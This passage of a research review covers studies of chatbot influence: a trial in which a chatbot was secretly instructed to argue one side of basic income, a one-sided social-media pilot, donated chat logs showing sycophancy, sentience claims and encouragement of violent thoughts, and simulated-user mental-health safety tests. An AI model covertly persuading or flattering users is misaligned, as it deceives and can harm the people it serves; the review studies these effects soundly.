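Among people who answered the final survey, being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who met the topic because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side, especially when it was supposed to argue against it. The effect on those reached is therefore

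0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never saw the assigned side argued. If a vaguer mention also moved some of them, the effect on each affected person was smaller. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0 to about 0.14 SD.

Open persuasion had ten times the effect of hidden persuasion. Everyone in the open group had a persuasive conversation, compared with about half of the hidden group, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five comes from the strength of the effect on those who had such a conversation, which was 0.36 SD in the open group and 0.07 SD in the hidden group. If the hidden arguments had reached every participant with the same force, the average shift would still have been only 0.07 SD. Velez and colleagues stress how rarely persuasive conversations occur in ordinary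 use, but in their trial the hidden arguments' weaker effect explained more of the difference than their limited reach.

The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was short. In a typical conversation where the hidden instruction took effect, the sentences naming basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The user was also trying to do something else, and someone who wants a budget may skip the sentence about economic policy.

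The arguments also reached people unevenly. People in the hidden group averaged about 65 conversations. If the chatbot had mentioned basic income in a random 3.4% of those conversations, about 89% of people would have seen at least one mention. Only 60% did, because some users often talked about money and work while others rarely did.

The chatbot's arguments did not have a larger effect on the third of people predicted to discuss the topic most often than on the third predicted to discuss it least. The researchers based these predictions on each person's conversations from the first four weeks. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. Even if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom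 third, and the margin of error around that comparison is nearly three times as large.

A pilot on the same service gives some idea of how much a hidden instruction can shift opinions when people do discuss the subject. In late July, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled people to a chatbot that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about five times the later effect of hidden persuasion on basic income. The subject was different, and so was the instruction, which was much less restrained and told the model to use the strongest evidence for benefits and not to volunteer harms. But the chatbot was forbidden to reveal its aim in both cases, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the arguments on basic income had so little effect.

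### Minutes compared with weeks

The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. A participant in the hidden group might have encountered the chatbot's argument in August but not answered the survey until the end of September. Because persuasion tends to fade, the comparison favours the open conversation.

To study this, Velez and colleagues identified people who had recently written a message that gave the chatbot an opening to mention basic income. They did this in all three groups, whether or not the chatbot was instructed to use such openings.

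| Opening before the final survey | Respondents | Average effect of hidden persuasion (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 289 | 0.12 |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.10 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.06 |
| All respondents | 2,566 | 0.03 |

Among people with an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect on those reached was about 0.14 SD, or two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. In the full sample, it was one fifth. Timing therefore seems to explain some of the difference, though the open conversation still had a much larger effect.

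People chose when to talk about money and work, so those who had done so recently may differ from everyone else, perhaps because they cared more about economic questions or used the chatbot more attentively. The researchers also did this analysis after seeing the main results. A fading effect would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes.

A better test would also have measured the open conversation's effect later. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey all the groups again four weeks after the first survey, but cancelled because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small. That made sense for the hidden group, which had little effect that could fade, but it meant they couldn't see how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect remained. If that effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the one-month study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 SD would have been left.

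In the pilot's later measurements, the effect had fallen from 0.17 to 0.10 SD three weeks after the social media discussions, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. The effect therefore faded even though the argument came through a service that people had used for weeks.

### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

The chatbot had more chances to bring up basic income than it would have had with most political issues. On the researchers' service, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5%. By comparison, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 0.7% about the war in Iran. A keyword search found mentions of the November 2026 midterm elections in about 0.7%.

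Figures from a commercial chatbot are similarly low for most of the year. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include questions about government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

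According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses different Anthropic data, also describes people looking for information, more often near elections.

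Anthropic found that requests for help deciding how to vote were far more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests, so they would have less knowledge to weigh against a slanted answer. The trial by Velez and colleagues ended about five weeks before the election and concerned an issue that users had rarely asked about, so it can't show how much a chatbot would influence someone who asks for advice while filling in a ballot.

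On the other hand, people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than average, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. So more openings might not produce proportionally larger effects.

### Users noticed something

The hidden arguments were short and infrequent, but they changed how people saw the service. Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, people in the hidden group agreed more strongly that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. These shifts were more than three times as large as the shift in opinion on basic income.

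They were only just significant after correction for the number of questions, and the researchers treated them as exploratory. People in the hidden group did not trust the service less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But everyone was paid to have ten conversations a week, so message counts are a poor guide to whether users would have left.

Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users do. They knew they were in a study, and the consent form stated that they might encounter persuasive information. People using a commercial chatbot have had no such warning and might notice less.

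The persuasion was much more obvious in the open conversation, which people rated 1.55 SD higher than the conversation about autumn for trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher for bias. This suggests that a company trying to influence its users would face a trade-off, because longer and more forceful arguments should persuade people more but are also easier to recognise. An outside auditor could also notice a chatbot's answers starting to favour one side by regularly asking it the same questions.

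### How much political risk is left

One way to read the trial is that single-conversation experiments greatly overstate the political danger of AI. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, made this case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* before the results came out. He argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are in a conversation. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because generating the arguments costs almost nothing, but reaching voters costs about as much as before.

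Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside the laboratory and found hardly any. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have volunteered their attention. In the 2026 midterms, one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 21 percentage points, as in the trial's open conversation, the average shift among targeted voters would have been about a third of a point.

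Tadepalli also notes that Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because many things move an election, and a half-point gain from advertising would be undetectable in a result that differed from the polls by four. Most of the advertisements were also not conversations, so their failure is little evidence about chatbots. His case is stronger on foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on groups that had used its models for such operations covered five of them, and none had reached a substantial real audience.

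The other reading is that a determined company could do considerably more than the researchers did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train the model to be persuasive, which Simon describes as having a larger effect than making the model bigger, and control which sources the chatbot finds when it searches the web. Its users may have relied on the product for years instead of four weeks. It could also give the same slant to hundreds of related subjects, although Velez and colleagues think auditors could detect this more easily.

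The trial tested only one very cautious instruction and one obviously persuasive conversation, so it doesn't establish Velez and colleagues' conclusion that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect. It didn't test anything in between, such as a chatbot that waits until a user asks about a policy and then gives a long, well-informed and one-sided answer without disclosing any aim. The social media pilot came closest to this, and it moved people by 0.17 SD.

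Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. If hidden persuasion does move one person in a hundred, a chatbot with 50 million users in a country could change 500,000 opinions. But opinions on basic income were relatively easy to change, and the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides.

The trial's three questions about basic income do not measure some kinds of influence, such as building relationships, directing attention and changing what people want. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts all three as persuasion. Linch agrees that AI probably does not yet outdo professionals in the real world, but considers its present abilities surprisingly hard to know.

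### Consent to being persuaded in secret

At the start, Velez and colleagues told participants the study's length and pay, and that they might be exposed to persuasive information. They did not reveal the topic or the secret instruction. Yale and Columbia, where the researchers work, classed the study as exempt, a category in US research rules for low-risk studies that don't need a full ethics review.

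Hidden persuasion can't be tested on people who know exactly what to look for, so participants got a general warning as a compromise. It let people refuse and gave those who joined some notice, which a company's customers would not get. But participants consented weeks before the treatment began, and agreeing to see persuasive information is different from agreeing that an assistant that helps with their finances will secretly argue against their opinions. The researchers could also read participants' conversations, and some participants had given the service a summary of their history with another chatbot.

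The likely harm is small for basic income, but the pilot raises a harder question because it concerned health. The instruction required the chatbot to drop the argument if a person expressed distress and direct them to help. But eight weeks after the discussions, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A parent could have relied on that impression when deciding whether to give a child a phone.

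Researchers who deceive participants usually debrief them afterwards by explaining the deception. Velez and colleagues describe their consent form, the ethics review and a system that alerted them to unsafe conversations, but no debriefing. Debriefing might help, since corrections reversed the effect of the conspiracy-promoting chatbots that Costello and colleagues tested. Basic income involves values as well as facts, so there may be no single correction, but researchers could tell each participant which side the chatbot had argued and present the case for the other. The open-persuasion group would have the most to gain, because their opinions had moved by half a point on a five-point scale when last measured.

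## Studying donated conversations and simulated users

Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot service to see what people told it over several weeks. Two cheaper methods need neither an experiment on users nor a company's help. In data donation, users obtain their own conversation history and give it to researchers, who can study the kind of material that OpenAI and Anthropic analyse with their own classifiers. In simulation, an AI model takes the user's place, as in OpenAI's pre-release tests.

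### How people donate their conversations

In the EU, data donation relies on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Separately, EU platform law lets approved researchers request data directly from the company.

For Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 300 people donated their histories. Each had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. Half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply but ChatGPT's export function still works. The donation had four steps:

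1. The donor read about the risks and gave consent.
2. The donor requested an export from OpenAI, which contains every saved message, its time and the model that replied.
3. The donor uploaded the conversations to the researchers' website, but not the file with their name and phone number.
4. The donor answered a survey about their age, gender and use of chatbots.

Donors earned $5 for the conversations and $2 for the survey. The researchers keep the data on secure servers and will delete it within three years of finishing the project.

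Names can still appear in the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, ran a script in the donor's browser that removed names and email addresses before anything was uploaded. But a script can't reliably remove details such as someone's job, illness and home town, which together can identify them. The researchers therefore publish only the labels they gave each conversation, and academics have to apply to read any of the text. Researchers can also buy access to conversations. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans from a commercial panel that pays its members.

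People who donate their chat histories wrote most of the messages before they had heard of the study, which largely removes the worry that they talked differently because they knew researchers were logging them. WildChat, a large public collection, comes from a chatbot service whose users knew their conversations would be shared. About 95% of those users had only one conversation. Even the WildChat users who met Karnam and colleagues' entry requirements had been active for an average of 333 days, compared with 714 for the donors.

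### Three years of ChatGPT use

The histories that Karnam and colleagues collected run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 138,000 conversations. GPT-4o labelled each exchange by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. The share of donors with at least one companion exchange in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

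That measure can rise simply because people use ChatGPT more. In May 2024, an average of 5.7% of a person's exchanges were companion exchanges. At that rate, someone with ten exchanges a month has a 44% chance of at least one companion exchange, and someone with twenty has a 69% chance, so doubling use would produce almost the whole increase. The average share of each person's exchanges is a better measure. It rose from 5.7% to 9.1%, so companion use did grow, but it was still a small part of what people did.

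The share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% to 60%, while the rate at which users treated ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, apparently in part because newer models made more suggestions.

Companion exchanges made up 35% of spoken exchanges and 14% of other exchanges. Karnam and colleagues suggest that speaking makes it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner, but the trial with OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab suggests that people who want company may prefer to talk aloud.

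Monthly averages also mix changes in behaviour with changes in who is using the product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella separated the two by tracking the same people over time. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, from December 2022 to February 2026. An AI classifier sorted users' messages into asking for information, requesting a task, and expressing feelings or reflections. Expressive conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth of the total. At least part of this growth came from changes in existing users' behaviour. Among 449 long-term users, the expressive share was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three, and it rose for 81% of them.

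Its size is much less certain. When one of the researchers checked 194 conversations, only 35% of those that the classifier had called expressive really were, although it did find 78% of the truly expressive ones. If those rates hold generally, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of

20% × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 9%

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore call their figures upper bounds. False alarms may also have become more common over time, as people added more personal background to practical requests. Nearly all the expressive conversations that one of the researchers read contained a request. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. People may have learned that giving more context gets them better answers, or newer models may lead them to share more, but it isn't possible to tell which from the logs.

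Public posts showed a similar trend. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support, or about becoming attached to it, began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o. When applied to the old posts, the researchers' monitoring method detects the rise by October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. What people post about may not reflect how they mostly use ChatGPT. But the similar trend among paid donors, a different group, makes it more likely that emotional use really increased.

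### Companion apps and delusional conversations

Donated conversations from companion apps are scarcer. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. They discarded very short transcripts and roleplay unconnected to the user's real life, which left 145. The donors chose which transcripts to give and also answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness.

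The researchers estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond in a given way when a user showed distress. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its transcripts involved 112 different characters, whose settings the researchers could not see. Comparisons between donors with better and worse mental health were exploratory because some groups contained very few conversations.

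Chu and colleagues could not measure change over time in these transcripts, but they could for the four-week study by Hwang and colleagues, whose generic chatbot ran on GPT-4.1. When users expressed inner distress, the chatbot's chance of asking a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Its chance of setting a boundary, disagreeing or referring the user elsewhere rose by about 4 percentage points a week. The mix of distress and other messages from users did not change detectably. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so its behaviour may have drifted as the shared history grew, which a test of a fresh conversation would not detect.

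Some logs come from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages obtained from 19 users or their families, many of them through a support group. An AI model checked every message for 28 features the researchers had defined. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, were sycophantic in more than 80% of theirs and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

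Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers suggest that such messages might keep people talking, or might only appear once someone has been talking for hours.

Everyone in this sample had come to harm, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The study is therefore good evidence of what such conversations contain, but it can't show how common they are or whether the chatbot started the delusions. Even the sycophancy figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because chatbots might flatter users who come to no harm just as often.

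### Limits of donated logs

Ordinary donors are also an unusual group. Those in the two large ChatGPT collections already did paid tasks online and were willing to sell their histories for a few dollars. Karnam and colleagues' entry requirements also excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT and stopped using it. If people who come to rely on a chatbot keep using it and others stop, the remaining histories will show growing reliance even if it is rare among everyone who signed up.

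Donors also control what they share. They can delete an embarrassing conversation before requesting the export, or decide not to donate because of it. They cannot consent on behalf of the people they discuss, such as a sister whose divorce they described. Information about family and friends was among the most common kinds of personal data in Karnam and colleagues' collection.

A log also contains no measure of how the person was doing, so it can't show whether heavier use caused someone's loneliness or resulted from it. A survey at the time of donation doesn't answer this, because it measures each person only once. Researchers could instead recruit people in advance, give them a loneliness questionnaire every month and collect their logs at the end. That would show which change came first, although something else in a person's life could still have caused both. It would also bring back the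 problem that people know someone will read their messages.

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) came closer by recording an outcome after every conversation. For four months, 40 people talked to an AI diary and rated their satisfaction after each session, 1,872 in total. The researchers randomly varied how much the diary remembered. Giving it more than a summary of earlier conversations changed average satisfaction by less than 0.06 SD, which fits the small effects of memory in the trials described earlier. They released the conversations with the ratings. But the study measured satisfaction with the chatbot rather than a social effect, and 37 of the 40 participants were women.

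### How simulated users work

One model plays the user, based on a description of a person's troubles, manner of speaking and aims. Another model scores the chatbot's replies against written definitions of good and bad behaviour. Because no real person is at risk, researchers can simulate a suicidal crisis hundreds of times.

Two recent tests follow this pattern. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, and *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRROR-Eval. Most of the MIRROR-Eval researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator.

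| | SIM-VAIL | MIRROR-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 30 profiles, combining five conditions such as depression or mania with six aims such as seeking reassurance | Six people, each at two stages of a suicidal crisis |
| Systems tested | Nine models, through programming interfaces | Six products in eight versions, through their public interfaces |
| Conversations | 810 | 960 |
| Length | Up to 10 turns | 20 turns |
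| Model playing the user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 3 |
| Model scoring the replies | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |

Unlike SIM-VAIL, MIRROR-Eval includes the instructions and filters that a company adds to its app, and neither Replika nor Character.AI had to agree to take part.

MIRROR-Eval used a model to check conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people. It found at least five instances in 77% of conversations with Replika and in 85% to 93% of those with three Character.AI characters. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok had one of the highest rates even though it recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations.

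Such large gaps are unlikely to be scoring errors, but the exact percentages depend on one model's judgement. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not rate the conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues, by contrast, had 27 clinicians rate exchanges from SIM-VAIL. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the scoring model's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The model therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as another clinician would, but clinicians did not agree closely on what counts as concerning.

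### What happens as a conversation lengthens

SIM-VAIL scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, and scores rose as conversations went on, fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

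Conversation length alone can't explain the rise, because part of it comes from the study's design. The simulated user was instructed to look for a failure and ended the conversation once it judged it had found one, so the worst reply tended to come last. The simulated user could also push harder after each safe answer.

In a second, more informative SIM-VAIL experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first chatbot reply that had scored 7 or more in a conversation and made two copies of the conversation from that point. One copy kept the original reply, and the other replaced it with a calmer reply. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower in the copy with the calmer reply, and the gap did not detectably shrink. A chatbot's mistake can thus make its later replies slightly worse.

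Another way to isolate the effect of conversation length is to keep the user's message the same and vary how much of the conversation comes before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. At each user message, a newer model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the excerpt alone and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added, a longer conversation than most safety tests use.

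The same study shows that a replay can easily exaggerate how much new models have improved. In the original excerpts, 86% of the chatbots' replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 16% of GPT-5.4's replies. But the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50%. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from how they chose the excerpts.

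Short tests may still rank systems correctly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for flattery, claims of human experience and similar behaviour, using 969 opening messages taken or adapted from WildChat. They then used 229 real conversations of two to five turns. The models broke the researchers' rules more often in the longer conversations, but the differences between models were similar. If that pattern extends to much longer use, a one-message test could help a company choose the safer of two models while understating how often either one breaks the rules.

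### Checking simulated users against real ones

Simulation can show how a system behaves with a given kind of user at a given point in a conversation, but not how the conversation would affect a real person. If a simulated user writes that it feels better, that is only a model's prediction of what such a person might write. Simulation also can't show how many people will ever have a conversation like the simulated one. MIRROR-Eval's rates, for example, are for users in a suicidal crisis, and most conversations don't involve one.

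Researchers usually check simulated users by asking people whether the messages look real. In SIM-VAIL, clinicians rated the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. But text can look realistic without resembling what users write. Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten by an AI, and the seven picked the real one only 29% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the two kinds of message probably differed, and the AI's version looked more human.

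Donated conversations would allow a stricter check of simulated users. Researchers could give a simulator the first half of a donated conversation, have it write the user's next message, and compare that message with what the donor wrote. Over many conversations, they could test whether simulated users reveal as much about themselves, change the subject as often and leave as soon as real ones do. When simulated users leave matters for any claim about long conversations, because one that continues long after most people would have stopped will reach situations that few people reach. Researchers would need to keep some donors' histories out of the simulator's design and use only those for the check.

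Replaying donated conversations, as in *DelusionEval*, keeps the real user's words but can't show how that user would have reacted to a better answer. If a new model gently questions a delusion in its second reply, the donor's third message still responds to GPT-4o's praise. A simulated user can react to the new reply, though perhaps not as the donor would have. Researchers could run both methods on the same systems, and if the rankings differed, they would have reason to doubt the simulated user.

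Donated logs could also help turn failure rates from simulations into estimates for ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of simulated crises and 1% of other conversations. If logs suggest that one conversation in 200 involves a crisis, the overall failure rate is

0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 1% ≈ 1.2%

About a sixth of all failures would then occur in crises. This estimate is reliable only if donors are representative of users, and people in a crisis may be the least likely to donate their conversations.

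## A legal right to data: ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

Donated histories come only from people who choose to share them, and simulated users have no lives for a chatbot to affect. From January 2027, the Digital Services Act (DSA) will require OpenAI to give approved researchers some of its internal data, which should provide another source. The DSA is a 2022 EU law on online services that places its strictest rules on the largest ones.

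### Why the law treats ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The threshold is an average of 45 million users a month in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both ChatGPT figures count only people who used its search features.

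The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web, but it can also answer from what its model learned in training. The Commission described it as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not contest the "hybrid" label.

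The other available category was "very large online platform", which covers social media and marketplaces. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that OpenAI might have welcomed that label. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and treating ChatGPT as one would have implied that its replies were somebody else's content.

By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being. It must also undergo a yearly independent audit, and it faces fines of up to 6% of its global revenue if it breaks the rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, OpenAI will have to repeat the risk assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It is unclear whether an update like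 the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would count as such a feature.

### A request, step by step

Suppose psychologists at a Dutch university want a year of data on emotional reliance among ChatGPT's users in the EU. Article 40(4) of the DSA lets "vetted researchers" obtain internal data to study systemic risks or assess a company's measures against them. The table lists the article's conditions, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, alongside what the team might submit.

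| Condition | What the team might submit |
|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | Employment contracts |
| Independence from commercial interests | A signed declaration |
| Disclosure of funding | The name of each funder, the amount and the duration |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | A security plan and an assessment of the privacy risks |
| Data and period necessary and proportionate | Reasons why a shorter period would miss slow changes |
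| A purpose connected with systemic risk in the EU | An explanation of how reliance may affect mental well-being |
| Free publication of the results | A commitment to publish them openly |

The independence condition would make it hard for OpenAI staff to take part, as they did in the March 2025 studies with the MIT Media Lab. Applicants would have to disclose any grant from OpenAI, like the one Zhao and colleagues received for their trial, and the grant might raise doubts.

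Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that applies the DSA. OpenAI's European company is Irish, so the final decision belongs to Ireland's media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the coordinators' role as assessing applications and acting as intermediaries between researchers and companies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) fills in the procedure:

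1. The team registers on an EU-wide portal and applies either to the Irish regulator or to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own country's coordinator, because it expects a high volume of applications.
2. If the Irish regulator approves, it grants the team vetted status for this project only. It then sends OpenAI a request specifying the data, the method of access and the deadline.
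3. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information. It must propose an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. OpenAI can also ask for mediation, but the outcome does not bind the regulator.
4. OpenAI either sends the data to the team or places them in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where the researchers can analyse them but not take them away. It must also supply documentation, such as a list of changes to the product, and it can't restrict the team's choice of software.

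### Deciding what to ask for

The team has to justify its request as necessary and proportionate before it knows what data OpenAI holds. *Seeing in the dark*, an article on Article 40, calls this a problem of "unknown unknowns". Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Tech Policy Press points out that the catalogues need not be complete. Researchers can request data that a catalogue omits, if they can guess that the data exist. Those studying emotional reliance have reason to think OpenAI holds relevant data, because it has published estimates of how many users show it.

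Those estimates also help the team choose a sample size. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 150 of them, and chance could move that number by about 24 either way. A sample of a million would contain about 1,500. For each person, the team could request monthly figures on time spent, the number of conversations flagged for emotional reliance, the model used and whether memory was switched on.

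Following a random sample of people from the start avoids a bias that comes with requesting data only on those flagged in the first month. The classifier would flag some of them during an unusually bad month, so the group would tend to improve afterwards even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

The team might not be able to get the flags. Tech Policy Press considers it unclear whether the rules cover inferred data, meaning information that a company works out from people's activity. A label such as "emotionally reliant" is inferred data. If the rules exclude such labels, the team would have to ask for the messages and run its own classifier on them, which is a much more intrusive request. OpenAI might also reply that it has no labels covering a full year because it runs its classifiers only on occasional samples. Article 40 does not oblige a company to create data it lacks.

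### Does the law cover conversation or only search?

The whole request could fail if the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function. Stan, drawing on a report by Politico, explains that under this narrow reading the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when the same person discusses whom to vote for. Emotional reliance mostly develops in the second kind of conversation.

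The narrow reading has some support in the law. The definition of a search engine covers services that search websites, and the user numbers behind the designation count only search. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not its messaging, which is a precedent for treating parts of one app differently. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), the researcher Tobias Mast considers the designation reasonable but raises a more general difficulty: the DSA was written for services that distribute other people's content, whereas a chatbot also creates its own.

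On the other side, Olaizola Rosenblat observes that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT can start a web search automatically. One reply may draw on a search and the next may not, which makes it hard to separate the search engine from the rest of ChatGPT. Six months before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had gone further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because it meets the same need for information.

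That argument suits factual questions better than companionship, since someone who tells ChatGPT about a lonely weekend is not looking anything up. Vermeulen and Lemoine have another argument that fits this case better. Article 34(1) requires OpenAI to assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as a related system even if it isn't a search engine itself. This would probably also settle research access, because Article 40(4) covers research into the risks set out under Article 34(1). The Dutch team would do best to rely on this argument, although Vermeulen and Lemoine say only that it could be made.

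If the narrow reading prevailed, the team might still obtain the exchanges in which ChatGPT searched the web, but these would give a distorted picture. For example, a man might ask about the side effects of an antidepressant, which triggers a search, and then talk for an hour about his marriage without triggering another. The team could receive only the first exchange.

When Mast commented on 3 September, the Commission had announced its decision but had not published the text. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether it regards search and conversation as one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) notes that, as of February 2026, no court had interpreted the definition of a search engine in a case about generative AI. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their own designations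 in the EU courts, so judges may eventually have to decide what ChatGPT's designation covers.

### Privacy, trade secrets and systemic risk

People who confide in a chatbot often reveal details of their health, sex lives or beliefs, which EU data protection law specially protects. The Dutch team would not need each user's consent if it could show another legal basis for using the data, such as research in the public interest. Working without consent would avoid the self-selection that weakens data donation, but researchers could then study people's most private messages without asking them.

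The Irish regulator has to weigh this case by case. It could require the team to work in a secure environment run by OpenAI or a third party. The team could use Phang and colleagues' method, in which classifiers processed the messages and the researchers saw only the results. That protects users better, but it makes classification errors harder to find, because nobody can read the misclassified conversations.

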